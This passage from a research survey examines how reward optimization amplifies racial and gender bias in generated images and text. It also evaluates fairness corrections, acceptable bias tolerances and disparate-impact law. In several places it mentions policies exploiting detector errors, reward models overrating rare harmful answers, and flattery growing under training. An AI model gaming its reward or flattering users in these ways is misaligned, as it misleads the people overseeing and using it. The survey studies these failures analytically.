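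Their results for ethnicity fit the simple prediction less well. HPSv2.1 scored white people slightly below average and Latino people highest. Yet with prompts that named no ethnicity, the white share of the videos rose from about 89% to 93%, by the paper's representation scores. No recognizable Latino people appeared before or after training, so the reward had no such videos to reinforce. The audit also conflicts with that of Magid and colleagues, in which HPS ranked white subjects highest, perhaps because the two studies scored different kinds of images.

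*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* reports a related effect in still images. Training two image generators against CLIP-based rewards reduced the variety of races and genders in their output.

### Automatic labels for race and gender

All of these figures depend on software that estimates a person's demographic group from an image. Magid and colleagues started with portraits of real people who had reported their own race and gender. They used CLIP to convert each portrait into a list of numbers, and averaged the lists for each of eight groups. They then labeled each generated image with the group whose average it most resembled.

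The labels describe appearance, since a generated person has no identity. Each image also had to be given one of four race labels, so a small difference in lighting or hair could change the label of an ambiguous face. The control measures some of this instability, which was greatest for Latino subjects.

A shared error is harder to rule out. CLIP was itself one of the rewards, and HPS and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of it, so optimizing against them could alter the features that CLIP associates with race more than it alters what a person would see. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the published examples show visible changes in skin tone and gender. Human labels for a sample of images would show how much it matters.

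Cai and colleagues did check their automatic labels against human judgments, using 400 videos. The correlation was 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, so there is more reason to trust the gender results. Magid and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the classifier for sexual content, which may flag some bodies more readily than others. The measure of bare skin partly protects against that error.

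### From image quality to moral signals

None of these rewards scores moral right and wrong. ImageReward comes closest, because its raters judged harmlessness along with fidelity and the match to the prompt. Optimizing against it still changed four in five Black subjects to white. HPS produced the largest shift, even though its developers had used a language model to remove bias from the training prompts. Asking raters to consider harm, or cleaning the prompts, evidently does not guarantee that a reward treats groups equally. When a rater compares harmless pictures of two doctors of different races, harmlessness favors neither picture, but a slight preference for one face can still enter the data.

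The results are most relevant to moral signals that score outputs depicting people or choosing between them, such as stories, reference letters or decisions about applicants. In these outputs, as in the images, the demographic group can differ between the options. The results are less informative about how a system treats the person asking.

The difference in optimization methods also limits the comparison. ReNO can follow the reward's gradient through the generator and change a face gradually, whereas best-of-N and GRPO can only use responses that the language model samples. A text system might therefore drift more slowly under an equally biased score. A moral signal could also counteract some of these effects, for instance by giving sexualized images low scores, without reducing a preference for white faces.

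## Attempts to correct the reward or the training

Researchers have tried to limit amplification by changing the reward model, changing how a system trains against it, and adding a penalty to keep the resulting policy from drifting. Their experiments used general human preferences, not an explicitly moral signal.

### Fairness constraints on the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, build fairness constraints into the training of the reward model. Their method, FARO, uses ordinary comparisons between two responses but attaches a demographic group to each comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model gives the rater's actual choice a probability of

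p = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

FARO limits how much the average of p can differ between groups. A developer chooses one of three constraints:

- **Demographic parity** requires the same average p for every group, within a set tolerance.
- **Equalized odds** requires the same average p for every group among the comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly, and again among those it ranks wrongly.
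- **Counterfactual fairness** requires the same average p for every group among cases that share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

The third name, counterfactual fairness, is confusing because it usually means that a decision about a person would stay the same if that person belonged to another group. FARO instead compares different cases that share an attribute, and it needs no counterfactual pairs.

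FARO trains with the usual loss plus a penalty for each violated constraint, and it raises the weight of that penalty while the violation lasts. Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining violation shrinks with more training and with more data from the smallest group. However, the proof assumes convexity, which neural networks generally lack, so it does not guarantee the result for a real reward model.

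A test on US employment data shows that the choice of constraint matters. Enforcing demographic parity reduced the gap it targets from 0.037 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy, but it left the equalized-odds gap almost unchanged at 0.11.

For language models, the researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences from more than 1,500 people who reported their demographic attributes. They then used the reward models to choose answers on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes. The table shows the bias scores on ambiguous questions; lower scores are better.

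| Starting model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy never dropped by more than two percentage points. But the first column comes from the original language models, not from reward models trained on PRISM without a constraint. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the PRISM data.

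The second test used HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many identities. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and kept the one that the FARO reward model scored highest. With Gemma under the equalized odds constraint, the selected responses were 19% as toxic as directly sampled ones, compared with 71% for the baseline. For the other two models, the figure stayed above 90% under every constraint.

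A lower toxicity score is weak evidence of equal treatment. Xu and colleagues found that toxicity labels can penalize harmless mentions of minorities. A response might therefore score as less toxic simply because it avoids mentioning the person's identity.

### Whether a fair reward produces a fair policy

Choi and colleagues also offer a theorem that a policy trained on a FARO reward should be at least as fair as one trained on an unconstrained reward, apart from a small error term, if both start from the same base policy and use the same KL coefficient.

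A reward model can satisfy FARO's constraints and still produce an unfair policy, because the constraints concern how well it matches each group's preferences and do not directly limit which group it favors when scoring responses. Suppose a man and a woman are equally qualified for a scholarship, and male and female raters of every age choose the man 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model then scores recommending the man 0.41 higher than recommending the woman. The average p is 0.52 for both male and female raters, and the reward model satisfies all three constraints exactly. At λ = 0.1, starting from an even split, the optimal policy recommends the man 98% of the time.

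A developer could fix this by labeling each comparison with the gender of the candidate the rater chose. Demographic parity would then require the same p for choices of men and choices of women, which forces the gap to zero when the candidates are otherwise equal. FARO allows such content-based labels, but PRISM's demographic labels describe the participants.

Even with those labels, the theorem fails in a simple case. Suppose the base policy recommends the man 60% of the time, while raters choose the woman 51% of the time. An unconstrained reward model scores her 0.04 higher, and at λ = 0.1 the optimal policy splits its recommendations evenly. If the reward model scores them equally, the optimal policy still recommends the man 60% of the time. Removing the score difference therefore makes the recommendations less equal, because the reward no longer offsets the base policy's bias.

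The error is in the proof's last step. A larger reward difference between two responses does produce a larger difference in their relative probabilities. But it doesn't follow that a smaller fairness violation in the reward must produce a smaller one in the policy, because the policy also depends on the base policy.

A fair reward may still help in many practical cases, especially if the base policy is close to balanced. The BBQ and HolisticBias results do not settle the question, because they come from using the reward model to choose among answers, not from training a policy with reinforcement learning.

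### Equalizing the scores

A reward model can be about equally accurate on two kinds of data and still score them very differently. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, trained a standard reward model that picked the preferred response in 74.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 73.2% of harmlessness comparisons. The *rejected* responses in the helpfulness data scored −2.26 on average, higher than the −4.15 average for the *preferred* responses in the harmlessness data. As with the reward gaps between academic disciplines, this matters mainly if a developer compares scores across prompts.

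Ouyang and colleagues treat reward as a resource to divide among comparisons. Each comparison receives an amount aᵢ, the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They measure fairness with a family of formulas that includes Jain's index, a standard measure of how evenly a resource is divided:

J = (Σ aᵢ)² / (n Σ aᵢ²).

The index is 1 when all n amounts are equal and 1/n when one comparison receives everything. Training either adds a fairness measure of this kind to the usual objective or multiplies the objective by it. Both versions brought the helpfulness and harmlessness scores closer together. Average accuracy on RewardBench changed little, from 78.1% to 78.4% with addition and to 77.5% with multiplication.

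This method needs no demographic labels, but it can miss a demographic bias completely. If raters favored the man by the same margin in every scholarship comparison, Jain's index would be a perfect 1. The only demographic evidence comes from a simple check on pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The standard reward model tended to score the more stereotypical sentences higher, and both modified versions reduced the difference. The researchers also trained policies with a DPO version of the method. Those policies did better on general benchmarks, but the researchers did not test them for group differences.

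Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, more directly target the gap in reward scores between responses from different demographic perspectives. They had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as members of different demographic groups, and scored the answers with reward models. Answers from a non-religious perspective averaged −6.3, for example, while those from a Buddhist perspective averaged −7.2.

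Their repair method, FaRM, takes pairs of answers to the same question that receive very different scores. It then adjusts the reward model to minimize

(1 − w) · E[(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))²] + w · ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The first term pulls the two answers' scores together. The second keeps the model's parameters, θ, close to their original values, θ₀, and w sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the reward model could satisfy the first perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

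FaRM reduced the average squared difference by 85% in a reward model based on Gemma and by 83% in one based on Llama, so the typical difference fell by roughly 60% in both. Li and colleagues also measured how often each reward model agreed with the preferences of people in different groups. The gap between the groups it agreed with most and least often, averaged over nine attributes, fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points for Gemma and from 5.5 to 3.1 for Llama.

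The repaired models were worse at identifying the better of two responses. Scores on the four parts of RewardBench fell by 3 to 6 points for Gemma and by 5 to 11 points for Llama.

Some of the apparent reduction in bias might also come from compressing the scores. If every score moved 60% closer to the average, the group gap would shrink by 60%, but so would the score differences that reflect quality. GRPO would undo this compression by dividing by the standard deviation. Compression cannot explain the more even agreement with different groups, since agreement depends only on which response scores higher. To measure how much of the gap FaRM really removed, a researcher would need to compare the gap with the spread of scores, both before and after the repair.

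FaRM also assumes that the paired answers deserve equal scores, which is reasonable if they express different values equally well. But if GPT-4o wrote a thoughtful answer for one group and a caricature for another, equalizing the scores would teach the reward model to ignore a difference in quality.

### Four objectives for paired prompts

Demir and colleagues changed the training but not the reward model. They added an extra objective to GRPO that connects the two prompts in each counterfactual pair, and tried four versions of it. They designed each later version to address weaknesses in the previous one.

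**Response Matching** penalizes the average difference between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same preceding text. The penalty is stricter than necessary because it also applies to harmless differences, such as "he" versus "she".

It was also easy to satisfy without treating people equally. One trained model described the role of a male change management executive in mostly general terms, but told a female executive to bring a gender perspective to every initiative. The average difference between the next-token distributions was still only 0.007. A few tokens can be enough to start a passage about gender, and they hardly affect an average over hundreds of tokens. Response Matching did well on tests with fixed answers but much worse on free-form responses.

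**Reward Symmetrization** compares rewards instead of wording. It scores a response y under its own prompt x, swaps the demographic words, scores the result under the other prompt x′, and averages the two:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

The function τ swaps demographic terms using fixed rules, turning "She can call her doctor" into "He can call his doctor" but leaving "Black Friday" unchanged. A response that scores well only under its own prompt now loses part of its advantage. Constants specific to one prompt still cancel in GRPO.

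However, averaging the two scores does not penalize inconsistency. A response that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats a response that scores 5 under both. Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the model added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about demographics. The researchers suspect this commentary scores well under both prompts.

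**Reward Expectation Matching** penalizes a difference between the average rewards for the two prompts, μ and μ′:

½ (μ − μ′)².

If μ is larger, the extra objective makes high-scoring responses less likely under the first prompt and more likely under the second. It can therefore close a gap partly by making one group's answers worse, although the ordinary reward pushes against this.

Its main weakness is that rewards under different prompts may not share a zero point. Because Skywork gives higher rewards under white and male prompts, two identical sets of answers would receive unequal rewards, and training would push the answers apart to close the gap. The trained model's answers still differed in substance between groups, and some framed advice around identity or diversity for only one group.

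**Transformed Reward Expectation Matching** solves the zero-point problem by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt. With y for responses to x and y′ for responses to x′, it minimizes

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

Suppose the model gives men and women the same answers, which average 5.00 under the female prompt and 5.24 under the male prompt. The previous objective would measure a gap of 0.24, but this one measures none because it compares 5.00 with 5.00 and 5.24 with 5.24. Now suppose the women's answers score 5.30 under the female prompt and the men's answers, after the word swap, score 5.00 under that same prompt. This difference of 0.30 comes from the answers, so training penalizes it.

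Matching average rewards across groups does not guarantee equal treatment. A model could give men a technical explanation and women an encouraging one, and if both earned the same average reward, the objective would not penalize the difference.

The AI judges rated this last version highest, and its remaining failures were mostly disclaimers and unrequested commentary. All four versions reached about the same reward as plain GRPO on prompts unrelated to demographic groups. They also weakened the tendency to write answers that score higher for the group named in the prompt. Under the last version, such answers still scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher than answers written for the other group, compared with a difference close to zero before training. Demir and colleagues conclude that every objective slows the growth of bias but "none prevents it".

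### The smallest penalty on the policy

A developer could also aim for a specific result, such as no increase in an unwanted behavior. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction that achieves this for flattery. They consider only policies that flatter no more than the base policy, and look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

The solution is ordinary training with a fixed amount c subtracted from the reward of every flattering response. The same calculation works for a choice between groups A and B. Under the two-group corollary, optimization multiplies A's odds by m_A / m_B, the ratio of the groups' average exp(r/λ). Subtracting c from the responses favoring A multiplies those odds by exp(−c/λ). The odds stay at their original value if the two factors cancel, which gives

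c = λ log(m_A / m_B).

If this number is negative, A's share would fall without a correction, so the flattery version sets the penalty to zero. To keep the balance between groups, a developer would need to penalize B instead.

When the two groups' score distributions differ only by a shift of δ, the right penalty on the higher-scoring group is δ. When the distributions have different shapes, subtracting the average gap can increase the bias. In the earlier example, A's average is higher by 0.2, but B's scores vary more (a standard deviation of 1.2 against 1). At λ = 2, the right penalty on A is 0.09, less than half the average gap. At λ = 0.5, optimization favors B, so the right penalty is 0.24 on B, and penalizing A by the average gap of 0.2 would increase B's advantage.

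The base policy may not be a good target either. If it recommends the man 60% of the time, this correction keeps him at 60%. An even split requires increasing the penalty by λ log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.04 at λ = 0.1. Whether an even split is appropriate depends on the candidates.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents an increase on average. But opposite demographic biases can cancel out in an average. In the earlier example of engineering and nursing scholarships, the single penalty would be zero, so a developer would need a separate penalty for each field.

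Any such penalty also requires a detector that recognizes the unwanted behavior during training. Detection is easy when a response names one of two candidates, but much harder when the bias lies in a colder tone or lower expectations. A policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. If the bias concerns the group of the person asking, a penalty on the group itself would cancel out, because it would be the same for every response to that person. The developer would instead have to penalize particular behaviors, such as simplified advice to women, and would need to know in advance which ones to look for.

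This correction remains theoretical. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced flattery under best-of-N sampling. They did not test whether their smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Helpfulness, labels and relevant differences

The loss in helpfulness depends on how strongly a developer applies a correction. In the best of the four paired-prompt methods, raising the weight of the extra objective from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the gap in yes-or-no decisions on DiscrimEval. It also lowered the general reward and worsened two other measures of bias: accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment and the judges' ratings of free-form answers.

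Most of the corrections also need demographic labels. FARO needs a group label for every comparison, and halving the sampling error for the smallest group takes four times as much data from that group. Combining attributes makes the groups smaller, since three genders and three employment categories already produce nine groups. FaRM needs responses labeled by group, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may be unavailable because of privacy or cost.

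The paired-prompt methods avoid collecting data about users, but the word swap handles only explicit terms for two races and two genders. It does not change names, so it could not turn a response written for Lakisha into one for Emily. It also swaps every supported term in a response, even when the term refers to someone else.

Someone must then decide when the demographic group should affect the answer. Demir and colleagues had an AI model sort their pairs using a labeling policy developed with domain experts. The model labeled 1,737 pairs as calling for equal treatment and 379 as calling for different answers, for example because a health risk differs between groups. It labeled another 466, including requests for advice before a blind date, as acceptable either way. Applying a correction to all of these pairs could remove useful information.

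In a separate run with mixed prompts, the researchers corrected the reward only for pairs that call for equal treatment. They tried two corrections, Reward Symmetrization and the transformed method, and AI judges rated the answers from both as better than plain GRPO's where the group matters. But the transformed method was less accurate than plain GRPO on multiple-choice questions that require different treatment. The gap on DiscrimEval grew to the same level under all three methods, so neither correction reduced bias in those decisions.

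## How much group bias such an objective could tolerate

No audit can show that a signal's group gap is exactly zero, so a developer needs to know how large a gap is acceptable. That depends on λ as well as the signal, because optimization multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(δ/λ), where δ is the gap. A gap of 0.02 turns an even split into 50.5% to 49.5% at λ = 1, and into 88% to 12% at λ = 0.01.

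### Working back from an outcome

It is easier to choose an acceptable difference in behavior first and then calculate which gap would produce it. One candidate is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring procedures. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose a system approves or rejects loan applications, and the base policy approves 50% of applicants from both groups. For group A, the signal scores approval and rejection equally. For otherwise identical applicants from group B, it scores approval lower than rejection by δ. Optimization leaves A's approval rate at 50% and multiplies B's odds of approval by exp(−δ/λ). Under the four-fifths rule, B's rate may fall to 40%, which means odds of 2 to 3. The condition is therefore

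exp(−δ/λ) ≥ 2/3, or δ ≤ λ log 1.5 ≈ 0.405λ.

At λ = 0.05, the gap must stay below about 0.02. Stricter standards require much smaller gaps:

| λ | Largest gap if B's rate may fall to 40% | If it may fall to 45% | If it may fall to 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.201 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.0040 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0020 |
| 0.01 | 0.0041 | 0.0020 | 0.0004 |

The limit also depends on the starting approval rate. If both groups start at 10%, the four-fifths rule allows a gap of about 0.25λ. If they start at 90%, it allows a gap of 1.25λ, which could raise B's rejection rate from 10% to 28%. An auditor who applied the four-fifths ratio to rejections instead would let B's rejection rate rise only to 12.5%, which again limits the gap to about 0.25λ.

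If the system must choose between one candidate from each group, every place given to A is lost to B. B's selection rate falls to four fifths of A's when A wins 55.6% of the time, so the gap can be at most 0.223λ, or about 0.011 at λ = 0.05.

With more than two groups, tolerances can add up. Choi and colleagues compare every group with a single reference group, and a developer can set a stricter tolerance for a vulnerable group. But two groups each within 0.02 of the reference group can still be 0.04 apart.

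### From the formula to a training run

These limits describe the fully optimized policy, so they can be far too strict for real training, which often stops earlier. Demir and colleagues used a λ of 0.001 on rewards that they standardized separately for each prompt. With that λ, the formula would allow a gap of only 0.0004 standard deviations, which probably no existing reward model could meet. But their runs probably ended long before the policy reached its optimum.

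A developer could instead add a known gap in a trial run and measure how strongly the training procedure acts on it. Suppose an added gap of 0.1 lowers B's approval rate from 50% to 45%. This lowers the log odds of approval by 0.2, the same change as under the optimal policy at λ = 0.5. If the effect grows in proportion to the gap, the four-fifths limit for this procedure is about 0.2. A longer run or a different model would need a new trial.

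Reward scales differ too, so a limit of 0.02 for one signal may be meaningless for another. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the scores for a single prompt helps make limits comparable. If scores are normally distributed and the policy is K nats from the base policy, the four-fifths limit in the loan example is about 0.405/√(2K) standard deviations. That is 0.20 at 2 nats, 0.09 at 10 nats and 0.04 at 50 nats.

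### The cost of checking

To estimate δ in the loan example, an auditor scores approval and rejection for an applicant from group A, changes only the group, and scores both again. Each pair gives one measurement of how much approval's lead over rejection changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / δ²

pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the measurements. If s is 0.5, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 4,900 pairs. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 takes about 19,600 pairs and a gap of 0.002 takes about 490,000.

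A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic for at least one reward model. Demir and colleagues scored identical responses under two prompts and found a mean absolute difference of 0.51 for race and 0.44 for gender. If the differences were normally distributed, their standard deviations would be roughly 0.6 and 0.5. These figures are for single responses, and the score gap between two responses could vary more.

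At that level of noise, even a large dataset may be too small. With one measurement each, Demir and colleagues' 1,737 equal-treatment pairs could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.034 or more. Adding new prompts would help more than scoring extra responses to the same prompts, because some of the variation comes from the prompts themselves.

Failing to detect a gap also does not prove that it is small enough. With 4,900 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.014, so an estimate of 0.01 is compatible with a true gap of 0.024. To show that the gap is below 0.02, an auditor needs about 5,400 pairs if the true gap is zero and about 15,500 if it is 0.01. Testing ten group comparisons at once requires a stricter significance level. With the usual correction, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 8,300 pairs per comparison.

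Auditing the trained system requires much less data, because optimization has already enlarged the effect of the gap. If training has lowered B's approval rate to 40% while A's remains at 50%, about 390 decisions per group are enough to detect the difference with the same reliability. But the developer finds out only after paying for the training, although a short trial run could give an earlier warning.

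### A bound based on KL divergence

Choi and colleagues derive a limit on unfairness that does not require knowing the gap. Let Δ be the largest difference between any two groups' rates, such as their approval rates. Their bound is

Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π_base) + √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_base)).

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the change in any event's probability between two distributions by √(KL/2). One group's rate could rise by that amount while another's falls by as much, so the gap between them grows by at most twice that amount, or √(2 · KL).

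The bound is too loose for most real training. Two rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing once the policy is 0.5 nats from the base policy. Best-of-N passes that point at four samples. It multiplies the probability of a response by N · U^(N−1), where U is the response's rank in the base policy on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.43 nats for three samples and 0.64 for four. The policy would have to stay within 0.005 nats of the base policy to guarantee that the difference grows by no more than ten percentage points, as in the loan example.

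The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst case, in which all of the policy's movement goes into treating groups differently. In practice, much of the movement affects length, style and accuracy.

The bound can also fail for small groups, because Choi and colleagues' proof measures the divergence over all prompts together, while their fairness metrics compare rates within each group. Suppose the base policy approves 50% of applicants in every group. After training, it approves only 1% of applicants from a group that makes up 1% of the total, and nothing else changes. The overall divergence is about 0.006 nats, so the bound would allow a difference of 11 points, but the actual difference is 49. The bound holds if the developer calculates the divergence separately for each group's prompts and uses the largest value.

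### Why low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a learned signal by its average error on test data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a low average error guarantees a good policy. The paper measures a policy by its *regret*, which is 0 for the best possible policy under the true reward and 1 for the worst. It calls a data distribution *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

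Their positive result is that if the data distribution gives every possible action in every situation some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. Without a penalty for drifting, a sufficient condition is

ε < [(1 − γ)/√2] · [range(J)/range(R)] · m · L.

Here R is the true reward for a single action, J is the total reward a policy can earn, γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and m is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action in the data. For a single prompt with a single response, the limit on average error reduces to about m · L/√2. If the rarest response makes up a millionth of the data and the developer wants regret below 0.1, the average error must be below 0.00000007 of the reward's range. Lukas Fluri writes in a summary of the paper that the condition is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

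A similar theorem covers training with a penalty. If the reference policy is not optimal for the true reward minus the penalty, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy.

The negative results fix ε in advance, as a developer would in practice:

- **Without a penalty**, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and everything that policy does has a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model can overrate exactly those actions with little effect on its average error.
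- **With many bad policies**, no data distribution is safe. This happens if at least 1/ε policies have regret of L or more and no two of them ever take the same action in the same situation.
- **With a penalty**, a data distribution is unsafe if the actions of a worst possible policy have a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C). The constant C depends on the environment, the penalty and L.
- **With Bradley-Terry rewards and a KL penalty**, data sampled from the base policy are unsafe if, for every prompt, there is a bad response to which the base policy gives a sufficiently small but nonzero probability.

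The last theorem applies to the standard way of training chatbots. Fluri and his coauthors expect its condition to hold for real language models, which give almost all possible responses a tiny probability. Their example is a harmful answer in which cat emojis replace the spaces. Such answers would be so rare in the data that a reward model could rate them highly without noticeably increasing its error.

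These are worst-case results, because a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. The researchers expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and describe their findings as only weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not ready for high-stakes uses.

Even when the responses are ordinary, a group can be so small that large errors about it barely change the average. Suppose 1% of the loan applications in a test set come from one group, and the signal underrates approval by 0.5 for that group and makes no errors for anyone else. Its average error is only 0.005, but at λ = 0.05 the group's odds of approval fall by a factor of about 22,000. Low regret would not protect the group either. If the stakes are the same for every applicant, a policy that treats this 1% as badly as possible and everyone else perfectly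 has a regret of only 0.01. A developer therefore has to measure errors and outcomes separately for each group.

### When a group difference is warranted

All of these limits assume that the right gap is zero, which is not always true. Demir and colleagues label a prompt pair *invariant* if both groups should get the same answer, *dependent* if the group changes what a correct answer contains, and *agnostic* if the answers could reasonably be the same or different.

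The policy gives four grounds for calling a pair dependent:

- one version of the prompt is factually impossible
- the answer has to list different people
- the group changes a health or risk assessment
- the request concerns a resource that differs between groups

The label must also include the specific content that would differ. Positively framed requests count as invariant by default, and unclear cases count as agnostic. Under these rules, about 15% of all pairs were dependent. Among pairs based on health questions, only 8% were, although health is one of the areas where real differences between groups matter most.

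A single limit for all three kinds would give misleading results. Suppose the correct score difference between groups is 1.0 in the dependent 15% of pairs, always in the same direction, and zero elsewhere. A perfect signal would then have an average gap of 0.15 and fail a limit of 0.02. A signal that scored all groups the same would pass, although optimizing against it could produce wrong medical advice. In a 2025 paper, Angelina Wang and colleagues used the term *difference awareness* for a model's ability to treat groups differently where appropriate.

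For dependent pairs, the limit should therefore apply to the difference between the signal's gap and the correct gap. Someone has to decide what the correct gap is. Demir and colleagues' AI judges score responses to these prompts by a separate standard that gives little credit for merely mentioning the group. To give a response more than half marks for using demographic information, a judge must name the claim or recommendation that makes the response better than an answer that ignores the group.

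People will disagree about where to draw these lines. If a reader considers the Medicare question dependent, the warning about disparities in care for a "black grandma" counts as successful training instead of bias. Demir and colleagues plan to release only the prompt pairs, without the scoring standards, to avoid presenting their own judgments as ground truth.

Even for invariant pairs, their definition requires only that the two prompts produce *approximately* the same distribution of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone, without specifying how close the distributions must be.

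### Zero, the base policy or human judges

Whether a system's bias seems tolerable also depends on what an auditor compares it with. Suppose human loan officers approve 50% of applicants from group A and 38% of equally qualified applicants from group B. The base policy approves 50% and 46%, and the trained system approves 50% and 42%. Compared with equal treatment, the trained system has a gap of eight points. Optimization has doubled the base policy's four-point gap, but the result is still a third smaller than the loan officers' twelve-point gap. The trained system would pass the four-fifths rule, with group B's approval rate at 84% of group A's, while the officers would fail at 76%.

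Comparing the optimized system with the base policy can show whether optimization amplified the bias, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether to use the system. The base policy may itself be biased, and applicants would never have dealt with it. If loan officers would otherwise make the decisions, comparing the system with them is more relevant to whether applicants would be better off.

Comparing the system with human judges can be too lenient, because a signal learned from human judgments may reproduce the judges' prejudices and still count as no worse than the judges. The comparison is also hard to make fairly, because past approval rates reflect both prejudice and real differences between applicants. People and the system would have to judge the same matched cases.

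Equal treatment avoids these problems for invariant cases, but it needs a tolerance above zero because, as Choi and colleagues note, perfect fairness is often infeasible.

### One policy used many times

A gap between groups that would be tolerable in one loan officer may be unacceptable in a policy that many lenders share. Suppose applicants from group A have a 50% chance of approval at each lender, those from group B have a 40% chance, and everyone applies to five lenders. If the decisions are independent, 97% of A's applicants and 92% of B's get at least one approval. If all five lenders use the same system and it always gives the same applicant the same answer, only 50% and 40% do. The gap is then about twice as large, and many more people in both groups get no loan. Strong optimization makes this outcome more likely because it pushes the policy toward giving the same answer every time.

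The effect also compounds when one policy makes several decisions in a row. An employer might use the same system to screen résumés, grade interviews and choose among finalists. If B's success rate is 80% of A's at each of the three stages, its overall success rate is 51% of A's. To keep the overall ratio at 80%, each stage needs a ratio of about 93%. With a base rate of 50% at each stage, the largest acceptable gap falls from 0.405λ to 0.144λ, or about 0.007 at λ = 0.05. Detecting a gap that small would take about 38,000 pairs if s is 0.5.

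With a shared policy, a developer who finds the bias can correct it everywhere at once, which is much easier than retraining thousands of loan officers. But this helps only if somebody runs an audit large enough to find the bias.

### Legal standards

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted. It helps agencies apply the *disparate impact* doctrine, under which a neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes a group, regardless of the employer's intent. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Congress added the doctrine to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991.

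The federal government is now retreating from the doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's rules on validation studies are unlawful. Employers use these studies to show that a selection test is related to the job. In the office's view, plaintiffs must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and show that an available alternative would serve the employer equally well with less disparate impact. In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

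Disparate-impact doctrine survives the DOJ opinion. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that employees can still bring private and state-law claims.

The four-fifths rule is in a weaker position. The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, and National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could still apply the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the White House was reviewing the proposal in October. That month, Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that a disparate-impact case was headed to the Supreme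 Court.

Even at full strength, the rule would be an imperfect standard for a group gap. It compares the selection rates of groups whose applicants may differ in qualifications, while δ measures the effect of the group alone. Title VII separately forbids employers to treat people differently because of their race or sex, with no 20% allowance. A system that rejects more people from one group in otherwise identical cases looks closer to this second kind of discrimination, although it is less clear how courts would treat a learned preference that nobody intended.

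The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning could also affect corrections for bias. The Justice Department objects that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, and someone could raise a similar objection to a training penalty that applies only to responses favoring one group. But a training method that matches the original system's performance with less bias is the kind of alternative that plaintiffs would need to present.

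European law does not set a numerical limit either. EU equality directives prohibit neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit decisions, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. These duties did not yet apply as of early December 2026.
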